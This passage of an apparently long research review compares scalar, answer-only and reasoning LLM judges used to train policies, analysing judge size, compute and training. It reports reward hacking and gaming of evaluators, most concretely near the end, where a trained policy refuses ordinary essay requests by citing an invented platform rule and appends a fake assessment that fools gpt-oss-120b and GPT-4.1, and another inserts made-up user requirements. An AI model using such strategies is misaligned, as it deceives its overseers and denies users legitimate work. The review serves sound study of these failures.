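The model with long reasoning accepted fewer deceptive answers at every size. The pairs also differ in their training, and none of these models is an answer-only judge, so the comparison doesn't refute the explanation. But it suggests that the amount of reasoning isn't what makes a judge vulnerable.

A judge's performance on the deceptive answers also doesn't reliably predict whether policies will exploit it in training. The fine-tuned reasoning judge accepted random text about half as often as the untrained one (10.6% compared with 20.8%), yet policies exploited only the fine-tuned judge with such text in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit the untrained judge. However, policies trained from the same base model did exploit the fine-tuned one, so weakness can't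 be the whole explanation.

The prompts may have made a difference. In the tests on fixed answers, the untrained judge's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The fine-tuned judge's prompt had no such instruction, either in those tests or, as the published exploits show, in training. If the untrained judge kept its own prompt in training, that one sentence could partly explain why it held up.

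Reasoning may also add little when the judge can see the correct answer. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge with and without reasoning, on two sets of more than 6,000 responses each. Reasoning raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on one set and lowered it from 96.2% to 95.9% on the other. With gains this small, even a minor new vulnerability could outweigh the benefit of reasoning. This could be different on open-ended tasks, where the judge has to find a response's flaws itself.

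Omitting the reasoning doesn't make a judge safe from overoptimization either. Accuracy fell during training against one of Wang's answer-only judges. But those judges couldn't see the correct answers, and that may matter more than whether a judge reasons.

Aggarwal and colleagues, most of them at Meta, take the opposite view, arguing that scalar reward models are prone to reward hacking because they don't reason. They report that policies trained with reasoning judges outperformed those trained with scalar reward models or rule-based checks, both on math and physics problems and on open-ended instructions. Their judges compared several responses at once, so reasoning wasn't the only difference. A better policy also doesn't show that its judge resisted exploitation for longer.

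### Choosing among many solutions

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) directly compares all three kinds of judge using best-of-n sampling. Each judge chose from the same solutions without seeing the correct answer, and the researchers then checked whether the chosen solution had the right answer. The judges were Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect. The scalar model learned to classify solutions and gave each a score from 0 to 1. The answer-only judge's score was the probability it assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. The reasoning judge generated 32 chains of reasoning, and its score was the average probability of "Yes" after them.

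The answer-only judge did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of output format, but the answer-only judge was also trained to generate correct solutions. That training improved its judgments, so it could explain the small lead.

Reasoning made a larger difference. On GSM8K, the policy alone solved 73% of problems, and choosing among 16 solutions with the 9-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised this to 93.4%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the reasoning judge matched with five solutions the accuracy that the scalar model reached with 32. None of these judges had been trained on MATH. In college mathematics, choosing among 32 solutions gave 56.1% accuracy with the reasoning judge and 53.0% with the scalar model.

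However, the reasoning judge had other advantages. It used far more computation per solution, although on college mathematics it could beat the scalar model with a single reasoning chain. For the math tasks, it also learned from explanations that Gemini 1.0 Pro generated with access to a correct solution.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues report that accuracy did not fall for any judge as n grew. But choosing the best of 32 is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of 2.5 nats, a quarter of what Gao and colleagues reached. Best-of-n also doesn't train the policy, so it never learns to produce deceptive answers more often.

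On harder problems, choosing by a scalar judge's score can be less accurate than taking the most common answer. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar model with a Bradley-Terry loss on correct and incorrect solutions, then used it to choose among solutions to AIME2025. A single solution was right 51.9% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 solutions raised accuracy to 60.8%, but taking the most common answer gave 66.6%. Best-of-n tended to fall behind voting when n was large, which Montgomery and colleagues attribute to wrong solutions with very high scores. Best-of-32 was still well above the accuracy of a single solution, though, and falling behind voting doesn't mean that best-of-n accuracy declined as n grew.

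The scalar model did better in combination with voting. One method groups the N solutions by final answer, averages the scores in each group, and subtracts a penalty for small groups. A group of k solutions with average score r̄ gets

r̄ − α ln N / (k + 1)

with α = 0.5. Suppose that 20 of 32 solutions share an answer and have an average score of 0.70, while one solution has a different answer and a score of 0.95. Best-of-n picks the outlier. With the penalty, the common answer gets 0.62 and the outlier gets 0.08. On AIME2025, this method reached 69.1%. A judge's isolated mistakes do less damage under this rule, because a wrong answer needs support from several solutions as well as a high score.

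Montgomery and colleagues compared this combination of scalar scores and voting with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge that also takes the vote into account. Scoring 32 solutions with the scalar model adds 2% to the computation needed to generate them, and having Heimdall check each one once adds about 155%. When Heimdall checked each solution twice, its most efficient setting, the scalar combination was more accurate until total computation reached the amount needed to generate about 35 solutions. Above that, Heimdall was more accurate, though it also had more than 20 times as many parameters as the scalar model.

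## How much of the difference comes from judge size?

Judge size doesn't explain why answer-only and reasoning judges train different policies. Within each kind, a larger judge usually raises the peak and often delays the decline. But in both 2026 studies, a 4-billion-parameter judge of the better kind did at least as well as a 14-billion-parameter judge of the other kind, though the studies disagree about which kind is better. Neither study gave the two kinds equal computing power, which is not the same as equal size.

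### Larger scalar reward models

Gao and colleagues trained scalar reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons, then optimized the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed d(a − b ln d), where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. One value of the coefficient a fitted all reward model sizes, while b fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the parameter count grew. Gao and colleagues interpret the lower b as greater robustness.

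With a fixed, b alone determines the peak. Gao and colleagues plotted their coefficients without listing the values, so this example uses invented ones, with a = 0.6 and b falling by 0.02 for each tenfold increase in size:

| Judge size | b | Distance to peak | Gold gain at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.20 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 30 million | 0.18 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| 300 million | 0.16 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
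| 3 billion | 0.14 | 26.7 | 3.7 |

Each equal reduction in b raises the peak by more than the last, but the formula still predicts an eventual decline for any judge with a positive b.

For best-of-n, both coefficients changed with judge size, and b again fell. Gao and colleagues label their predicted maximum gold scores a/(2b), but that expression gives the distance at which the peak occurs. The maximum score is a²/(4b).

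Size might matter only because larger judges are more accurate. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to overoptimization, whether that loss came from more parameters or more data. They found weak evidence for this in best-of-n scores at n = 1,000.

In the RRC experiments by Wang and colleagues, replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the Llama policy's win rate by 2.7 to 4.4 points, depending on the kind of judge. Sampling error on each gain is about 2 points, so the results don't show that size helps one kind more than another.

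### Larger answer-only judges

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, increasing the answer-only judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The higher peak is better evidence of robustness than the delay, because the number of steps to the peak also depends on how fast the policy changes during training.

In Wang's math experiments, policies also took two to three times as many steps to start exploiting a 7-billion-parameter answer-only judge as a 3-billion-parameter one.

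### 4B reasoning against 14B answer-only

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gold score collapsed under the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge but not under a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters. If size drove the difference between the two kinds of judge, the larger one should have held up better.

Static agreement doesn't explain the gap either, since the answer-only judge agreed with the gold evaluator slightly more often. Under Gao and colleagues' hypothesis, the more accurate judge should be at least as robust. If agreement is a fair substitute for validation loss, the hypothesis fails here, though it may hold among scalar models trained in the same way.

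Size still matters among reasoning judges. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a higher peak gold score than the answer-only judge of the same size, but the scores of the policies trained against it then declined. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, scores didn't decline during the run, so the extra size either prevented the decline or delayed it past the end of the run. Size alone wasn't enough, because even the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to collapse when it hadn't been trained on the gold evaluator's reasoning.

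### Larger judges in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues held the policy at 4 billion parameters and varied the judge from 0.6 to 14 billion. The table lists the policies' gold Elo ratings for the three largest judge sizes, all from the same arena. The ratings for the 4B reasoning judge are approximate because they come from subtracting the published gaps.

| Judge size | Answer-only, peak | Answer-only, best five snapshots | Reasoning, peak | Reasoning, best five snapshots |
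|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1,488 | 1,467 | about 1,350 | about 1,325 |
| 8B | 1,549 | 1,513 | 1,507 | 1,488 |
| 14B | 1,719 | 1,630 | 1,451 | 1,437 |

Answer-only judges kept improving with size up to 14 billion parameters, well beyond the size of the policy. At its peak, the policy trained with the 14B judge would beat the one trained with the 4B judge about 79% of the time. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the policy.

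The 8B reasoning judge did slightly better than the 14B one. The 56-point gap between them corresponds to a win rate of 58% and could easily be due to chance, since there was only one training run per judge.

The table also contains the reverse of Liu and colleagues' result. The 4B answer-only judge produced a peak of 1,488, compared with 1,451 for the 14B reasoning judge. This lead is too small to show that the smaller judge was better, but the reasoning judge clearly didn't come out ahead, despite having 3.5 times as many parameters.

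Judge size can't explain the answer-only side's lead in the matched settings, where both judges had the same number of parameters. The lead also didn't shrink steadily as judges grew. With the 4B policy, it was widest for the 14B judges.

Larger judges may do better partly because they resemble the gold evaluator. It is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so a larger Qwen3 judge is closer to it in size and may share more of its preferences. The same concern applies to Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the proxies and the gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture.

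### How much is a doubling worth?

Raychev and colleagues summarized their 16 runs with a formula for a policy's gold rating:

Y = b₀ + b_P log P + b_R log R + b_M M + b_MP M log P + b_MR M log R

P is the policy's size, R is the judge's size, and M is 1 for a reasoning judge and 0 for an answer-only one. The last two terms let the effect of size differ between the two kinds of judge.

| Fitted gain per doubling | Peak rating | Average of best five snapshots |
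|---|---|---|
| Judge size, answer-only | 145 | 136 |
| Judge size, reasoning | 113 | 116 |
| Policy size, answer-only judge | 186 | 176 |
| Policy size, reasoning judge | 113 | 119 |

The answer-only side led by an average of 126 points at the peak, so switching from a reasoning judge to an answer-only one helped about as much as doubling the judge's size.

The formula accounts for 95.2% of the variation in the best-five ratings. However, every term has a separate version for reasoning judges, so the formula amounts to two unrelated fits, each using three coefficients to describe eight runs. A formula this flexible can closely match a small set of results without predicting new ones.

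The formula also poorly predicts the individual steps in the judge-size sweep. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters is about 0.8 of a doubling, so the formula predicts that the reasoning judge's peak will rise by roughly 91 points, but it fell by 56. For answer-only judges, the formula predicts a gain of 145 points from 4 to 8 billion parameters, but the actual gain was 61.

The fit also does not establish that answer-only judges benefit more from size. Their gain was 31 points larger, but this difference could be chance. A rough calculation from the scatter of the runs gives a standard error of up to 18 points for each gain and about 25 points for the difference.

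The runs don't cover enough combinations of judge and policy size to support a general rule either. The formula assumes that doubling judge size helps every policy equally, but the runs varied judge size only for the 4B policy, so they can't test this. Raychev and colleagues call the fits descriptive and warn against treating them as predictions for larger models.

### Very large judges can still be fooled

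Huang and colleagues extended their test of deceptive math answers to judges with 72 billion parameters. Larger judges generally accepted fewer of these answers, but size didn't reliably prevent the errors. The general Qwen2.5-72B model accepted 1.2% on average, while the math-specialized version of the same size accepted 12.0%. The math versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters accepted about 23%, so a tenfold increase from 7 billion only halved the rate.

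Some weaknesses appeared at one model size but not at the next size up or down. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of the answers in a category called "answer explanation", while the 14B and 72B models accepted none. The 32B model's average acceptance rate across all 13 categories was only 2.6%. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward whichever trick earns the most reward, so a judge's worst category is more informative than its average.

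A small judge can also resist these tricks better than a large one, as the half-billion-parameter version of xVerify did. None of these results shows how size affects a peak, because Huang and colleagues did not train policies against the larger judges.

### Equal size doesn't mean equal compute

Two judges with the same number of parameters can cost very different amounts to run. By a common estimate, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A judge with N parameters that reads L tokens and writes T therefore needs about

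2N(L + T)

operations per judgment. An answer-only judge writes only a token or so. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote 982 tokens on average, and versions trained to reason more briefly wrote 200 and 43.

The table shows the estimate for instructions, prompt and response totaling 1,000 tokens, assuming the 4B reasoning judge writes as much as the 8B one.

| Judge | Tokens written | Operations per judgment |
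|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 8B | 1 | 16 trillion |
| Reasoning, 8B | 982 | 32 trillion |
| Answer-only, 14B | 1 | 28 trillion |
| Reasoning, 4B | 982 | 16 trillion |

At equal size, the reasoning judge needs twice as many operations as the answer-only judge. But the 4B reasoning judge needs fewer than the 14B answer-only judge when the input is longer than about 390 tokens. Many inputs are probably longer than that, since the instructions alone take up a few hundred tokens. The 4B reasoning judge's better result is therefore unlikely to come from using more operations per judgment.

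A model takes longer to write tokens than to read the same number, because it can read many at once but writes them one at a time and has to load its weights from memory at each step. Processing many responses together reduces the loading time per response but doesn't eliminate it. Hosting the reasoning judge took Liu and colleagues about 3,800 GPU-hours per run, as much as training the policy.

The judges also used unequal amounts of training compute. Liu and colleagues report about 80 GPU-hours for each pass through the supervised data and 640 GPU-hours for every 100 steps of GRPO. Answer-only judges did best after one or two passes, or 80 to 160 GPU-hours. Reasoning judges needed two or three passes plus 100 to 200 GRPO steps, or roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours.

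Raychev and colleagues compared two ways to divide 12 billion parameters between policy and judge. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge reached a best-five average of 1,645, compared with 1,513 for a 4B policy and an 8B judge. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy and 8B judge did better, averaging 1,488 compared with 1,402. Total parameter count doesn't measure compute, and they caution that neither result identifies the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

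### A compute-matched test

A fair test would start from a budget per judgment and build the best judge of each kind that fits it. With 1,000 tokens to read, 28 trillion operations would pay for any of these:

- a 14B answer-only judge
- a 7B reasoning judge that writes 1,000 tokens
- a 4B reasoning judge that writes 2,500 tokens

A 14B scalar reward model would also fit the compute budget, because it too scores a response in a single pass. The same policy would be trained against each judge several times, with different random seeds, until well past the peak in gold reward. Repeating the test at several budgets would show whether the best kind of judge changes with more compute.

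Another version of the comparison would match total GPU-hours, including those used to train the judge. If one judge needed less compute, researchers would have to decide how to use the GPU-hours left over. More training steps would only push a policy that has already peaked further into decline, so a larger judge or more labels would be a better use.

Montgomery and colleagues made a comparison of this type by plotting accuracy against total computation, but they chose among finished solutions and did not train a policy. Neither 2026 study matched compute, and Raychev and colleagues say so.

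Matching the compute used per judgment probably wouldn't reverse either study's ranking. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the 14B answer-only judge likely already used more compute per judgment and still led to collapse. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning judges used more at every size and usually trained worse policies. Giving the answer-only judges enough extra parameters to match would probably have widened their lead. Matching the compute used to train the judges could matter more, especially in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the reasoning judges received several times as much.

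## How much of the difference comes from how the judge was trained?

Differences in judge training probably explain much of the disagreement between the two 2026 studies. Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning, while Raychev and colleagues rewarded theirs only for correct verdicts. When Liu and colleagues left out the imitation, gold scores declined much as they did with answer-only judges. The two results are therefore compatible, but nobody has tested whether imitation would make reasoning judges the better choice for creative writing too.

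### The two studies side by side

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | general instructions | creative writing |
| Judge data | about 164,000 scored responses, written by language models | about 21,800 labelled pairs of stories, written by people |
| Training of answer-only judges | supervised fine-tuning on gold scores | supervised fine-tuning on gold verdicts |
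| Training of reasoning judges | imitation of the gold evaluator's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on gold verdicts |
| Policy training | GRPO, no KL penalty by default | online DPO, β = 0.02 |
| Score format | single responses, 0 to 9 | pairs, judged in both orders |
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first | fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, answer-only |
| Training length | up to 1,200 steps | about 460 steps |
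| Better judge for training | reasoning | answer-only, in seven of eight settings |

Both studies trained their answer-only judges in essentially the same way, but gold scores collapsed under all of these judges in one study and mostly held up in the other. The training of the reasoning judges can't explain this disagreement about answer-only judges, so at least one other difference listed in the table must contribute to it.

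Training length is a good candidate explanation for the difference, since the creative-writing runs may have ended before their answer-only judges failed. A creative-writing policy generated about 177,000 responses (460 steps of 192 prompts, with two responses per prompt). A policy in the other study generated at least 1.2 million, even if its batch size of 1,024 counts responses rather than prompts.

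Raychev and colleagues trained their judges on stories written by people and then used them to rate stories written by a language model. That mismatch should have had the opposite effect, making their judges easier to exploit.

### Reasoning judges without the imitation stage

In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reasoning judges acquired most of their skill through imitation. After that stage, 5% to 10% of their outputs were still malformed, for instance because the judge repeated itself without stopping. GRPO cut this to less than 1%, which accounted for most of the improvement from the second stage. For a predicted score ŝ and a gold score s, the GRPO reward was

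1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

with −1 for an invalid score. A prediction one point off therefore earned 0.99, and one three points off earned 0.89.

For the ablation, Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation and trained new reasoning judges with GRPO alone. Agreement with the gold evaluator fell only from 85.9 to 85.1 for the 4-billion-parameter judge and from 89.3 to 86.0 for the 8-billion-parameter judge. The effect on policies trained against these judges was far larger. They still learned to score highly with the judges, but their gold scores declined in much the same way as under answer-only judges.

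This recipe is close to the one Raychev and colleagues used. They added a bonus for judges that chose the same story in both orders, but it had no real effect. The bonus doubled the reward for every correct verdict in a group, and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which also doubled, so the change cancelled out. Their reasoning judges were therefore rewarded, in effect, only for correct verdicts.

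If Liu and colleagues had tested only this recipe, they would have seen both kinds of judge fail and had little reason to recommend reasoning judges. Their results therefore don't conflict with a study that used the recipe and found reasoning judges no better. But the ablation doesn't predict that answer-only judges would do better, so their advantage in creative writing still needs an explanation.

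### Why the explanation remains unproven

Imitation of the gold evaluator can't be tested directly in the creative-writing experiment, because the evaluator there gives only answers and produces no reasoning to imitate. Raychev and colleagues instead trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate the reasoning of the off-the-shelf Qwen3-32B, the model from which they had built the gold evaluator. The judge's agreement with the gold labels rose only from 60.0% to 64.7%, compared with 83.2% after GRPO, and they trained no policies against the imitation-trained judge. Because the off-the-shelf Qwen3-32B had not learned the gold evaluator's preferences, this result is weak evidence about the effect of imitating a gold evaluator's own reasoning.

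The ablation result may mean that imitation taught the judges to assess responses more soundly. Imitation may also have given them the gold evaluator's blind spots, so its scores would not show a decline in response quality. A judge trained by GRPO alone would be more likely to make mistakes that the gold evaluator does not share and would catch.

The deceptive answers that Liu and colleagues found at least partly support the second reading. The ablation can't distinguish between the two readings because it used the same gold evaluator throughout.

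### Written criteria and shorter reasoning

Liu and colleagues also tested whether guidance from the gold evaluator would help an answer-only judge. For each instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote a numbered list of criteria for a good response. A 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge received these criteria both during its own training and when it was used to train policies.

The criteria helped most before fine-tuning, when they raised the judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, they raised it from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge, but the policies' gold scores still declined.

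Knowing what to look for was therefore not enough. But gpt-oss-120b wrote the criteria without seeing any response, so they contained none of its reasoning about whether a particular response met them. The judge lacked that reasoning in training and also could not reason while scoring. It would be informative to train a judge on the gold evaluator's full reasoning but have it answer directly during policy training. If gold scores then held up, the benefit would come from what the judge had learned, not from reasoning while scoring.

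Another ablation varied how much the gold evaluator reasoned. The evaluator's "low" and "medium" settings produced shorter reasoning for the judges to imitate. The table lists these judges with the others.

| Judge | What it learned from | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | scores | 87.8 | decline |
| Answer-only, 14B | scores, with written criteria | 89.7 | decline |
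| Reasoning, 4B | scores | 85.1 | decline |
| Reasoning, 8B | scores | 86.0 | decline |
| Reasoning, 8B | scores and brief reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | decline |
| Reasoning, 8B | scores and medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | better than with brief reasoning, worse than with long |
| Reasoning, 4B | scores and long reasoning | 85.9 | no decline |
| Reasoning, 8B | scores and long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | no decline |

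Imitation alone doesn't protect a policy, because the judge that imitated brief reasoning failed too. That judge also had the disadvantage of less training data, about 125,000 examples instead of 164,000, since Liu and colleagues kept only cases in which the gold evaluator reached the same decision with brief reasoning as with long. This filter probably removed many of the harder cases.

Two 8-billion-parameter judges in the table have the same agreement, 85.99 before rounding. One was trained to imitate medium-length reasoning, and the other learned from scores alone. Policies trained with the first judge appear to be better, especially those that started from Qwen2.5. Static agreement can't explain that difference, so this pair also suggests that the training method matters.

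### Trained and off-the-shelf judges

In the creative-writing study, Raychev and colleagues also trained policies against judges they had not fine-tuned. The judges and policies all have 4 billion parameters, and the ratings come from one arena.

| Judge | Peak gold Elo, off the shelf | Peak gold Elo, after judge training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 476 | 961 | 485 |
| Reasoning | 542 | 803 | 261 |

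The reasoning judge trained the better policy when both judges were used off the shelf, but the answer-only judge did so after both were trained. The untrained and trained versions of each judge shared a base model and format, so the answer-only judge's lead in this setting came from training and not from the format alone. Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts improved the answer-only judge far more than GRPO on verdicts improved the reasoning judge.

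The reasoning judge's initial 66-point lead is small. It corresponds to winning 59% of comparisons, and scores for single snapshots in these runs changed by more than 66 points within ten steps. With one run per judge, the two might have started equal. Even so, the answer-only judge gained much more from its training.

The benefit of training the reasoning judge was also smaller at the end of the run than at the peaks. By then, the policy trained with that judge had fallen to roughly the level of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf version. For the answer-only judge, the policy trained with the trained version stayed ahead of the one trained with the off-the-shelf version throughout.

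Liu and colleagues tested one off-the-shelf judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasoned before scoring. The judge soon gave the policies higher scores, but their gold scores barely improved. Fine-tuning the same model by imitation produced the steep late gains described earlier. Both studies therefore found that training a judge on gold labels raises the best quality a policy reaches.

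On math problems, fine-tuning had the opposite effect in one case. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning judge to make its reasoning more concise, and the policy exploited this judge but not the version without fine-tuning. They selected the training examples only by whether the verdict matched GPT-4o's, so a judgment that reached the same verdict through poor reasoning would have passed the filter.

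Fine-tuning also made the judge easier to fool with several kinds of fixed deceptive text. It accepted 16.1% of answers containing injected instructions, up from 5.3%, and 35.0% of answers with a misleading opening, up from 21.7%. One such opening was an AI assistant's claim to know that the answer is correct.

The result resembles the ablation by Liu and colleagues, since in both cases the judge's reasoning was assessed only by whether it led to a correct verdict. But fine-tuning doesn't always make a reasoning judge exploitable, since general-verifier resisted exploitation in the same experiments. The math judges also had a narrower task, because they could see the correct answer.

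### A more accurate judge, a worse policy

Raychev and colleagues also stopped the training of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy on the gold labels rose throughout:

| GRPO steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

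The version of the judge from step 250 trained a better policy than the one from step 300, although it was 3.1 points less accurate. Both versions have the same base model, size, format and training method, so this comparison is better controlled than those between different kinds of judge.

Memorization is an unlikely cause because by step 300 the judge was still far from finishing one pass through its training set. At 16 prompts per step, it had seen at most 4,800 of about 43,600 comparisons, counting each pair in both orders.

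The evidence is still thin. Raychev and colleagues published the policies' ratings only as smoothed curves, and these runs used 40,000 prompts, fewer than half as many as the main runs. One unlucky run with the step-300 judge could have produced the reversal. The result is a good reason to try several versions of a judge before choosing one, but it doesn't support a rule about when to stop training it.

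They suggest that the reversal may occur because GRPO rewards only the verdict, not whether each step of the reasoning is sound. A judge could therefore learn reasoning that happens to give the right answer for stories written by people but fails for stories written by a policy. They did not examine the judges' reasoning to test this.

### What training on verdicts does to a judge's reasoning

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did examine such reasoning, using HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences in which annotators explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons, such as "response A exceeds the character limit". A language model then matched these with the judge's reasons, using each reason at most once. The judge's rationale consistency is the share of human reasons that were matched.

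They trained two versions of a judge with the same GRPO pipeline. One earned a reward for the correct verdict alone. For the other, the reward was

(1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × AP

where AP, or average precision, is higher when the judge lists more of the human reasons and puts them first. Suppose an annotator gave four reasons and the judge matches three. If those are the first three on its list, AP is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If they come second, third and fourth, after an irrelevant reason, AP is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4 = 0.48. A judge trained on verdicts alone would get a reward of 1 in both cases, and also if none of its reasons matched.

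Training on verdicts alone made the reasoning less like the annotators'. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate set of 207 creative-writing comparisons. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The two versions still earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts during training, so a developer tracking only that reward would have missed the change.

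With the combined reward, consistency rose to 37.2% on HelpSteer3 but only to 25.3% on creative writing. The judge had learned from HelpSteer3 explanations, and on unfamiliar material the main benefit was preventing the deterioration.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then used each version to train a 30-billion-parameter policy and tested the policies on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses. On creative writing, the policy scored 69.1% with the combined reward and 62.0% with verdicts alone. On difficult prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a gap that could be due to sampling error.

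Of the experiments in which the reasons came from people, this is the closest parallel to the imitation ablation. It supports the idea that training on verdicts alone weakens a reasoning judge in ways that harm the policy. But the scores are for finished policies, so they don't show whether either policy had passed its peak. The experiment also had no answer-only judge for comparison.

### When the gold standard is human preference

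Liu and colleagues could easily give the judge access to the gold evaluator's reasoning, because every label came with a full example to imitate. But people usually give only a verdict, as did the Reddit users whose votes the creative-writing study used.

Developers can ask annotators to explain their choices, as HelpSteer3's creators did, but these explanations still contain much less than a model's reasoning. They typically list a few points and may omit whatever the annotator considered and dismissed, or never consciously noticed. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that annotators who already explain their choices can list separate reasons with little extra effort, but name the cost of high-quality annotation as the main obstacle to using more of it.

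The cheaper option is to have a strong model write the reasons and use human labels to check the verdicts. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model for this. The model first lists the differences between two responses and marks which ones matter. It then writes criteria from that list without seeing the responses, so that it can't tailor the criteria to a favorite. Finally, it applies the criteria and picks a winner. *RightDiff* hides the human label from the model throughout and discards every example in which the model's choice differs from that label.

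They first train the judge to imitate the surviving examples, then apply GRPO with a reward that requires both the right verdict and reasons that match the model's reference reasons. They count only as many of the judge's claims as there are reference reasons, to keep it from listing dozens of differences just to get a match.

The filter guarantees that a person would agree with the verdict, but not with the reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the annotator preferred, so filtering by human label would keep both judgments. O3's explanation included three of the annotator's four reasons. O3-mini's included none of them, and instead credited the response for its emoji and for describing itself as under 100 characters.

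Even the best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. The measure is somewhat harsh, because models could list only a fixed number of reasons and got no credit for valid ones the annotator left out. A limit of five, for example, would cap the score at 71% when the annotator gave seven. Still, a judge trained to imitate a model's reasoning learns that model's grounds for a preference, and human labels correct those grounds only when they lead to a verdict that differs from the human one.

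## Can the gold evaluator tell better policies from deceptive ones?

The gold evaluator cannot always tell better policies from deceptive ones. Its scores measure quality only while it judges the policy's new outputs correctly, and optimization keeps producing outputs unlike those anyone has checked it on. In Liu and colleagues' study, the gold evaluator gave top scores to a policy that refused ordinary requests. In Raychev and colleagues' study, a second judge did not confirm the gold evaluator's ranking. Neither study used a human panel. In other comparisons, human raters have preferred policies trained with reasoning judges to those trained with scalar reward models, but those comparisons had no answer-only judge.

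### Refusals that earned top scores

Liu and colleagues found that the Llama policy they trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse requests. In a published example from step 1,100, the user asks for an essay of at least 350 words on habits worth changing. The response is a refusal that cites a supposed platform rule against the task, followed by text made to look like someone else's assessment of the finished response. This fake assessment contains an invented rule that exactly fits the request and an assertion that the refusal was correct. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy consistently in the more than 100 outputs they inspected.

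The gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned about this response before scoring it. It treated the invented rule as real, found nothing adversarial and gave the maximum score of 9. Refusing would have been right if the rule had existed, so the error was in the premise, and more reasoning doesn't help an evaluator that starts from a false one.

Better instructions didn't help either. The scoring prompt already warned the evaluator about text crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues then changed the prompt's format, content and structure, added rules against this particular strategy, and placed rules in the system prompt, which a model should prioritize over the text it is judging. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-120b to resist injected instructions, but it still failed to detect the deception.

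### The same policies on a public benchmark

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, an evaluator not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The benchmark has 250 creative-writing requests and 500 "hard prompts", mostly on software and math. The scores below are win rates against the baseline, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
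|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the single-response reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

The policy that refused requests scored 89.6% on creative writing. Its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is within the margin of error, but its leads over o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are not. All three were frontier models in early 2025, while the policy has only 8 billion parameters.

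Refusing worked less well on the hard prompts, but the policy trained with the pairwise judge had a strategy that worked on both sets. It extended the user's request with requirements that its own response met and the other might not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own. Without the style adjustment, this policy won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of those on hard prompts. The instructions for hard prompts tell GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, but this didn't protect it.

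The transfer was weaker for policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which did not perform as well on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in starting model. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the deception would fool another company's model. Arena-Hard-V2 offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

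### What a rising gold curve can hide

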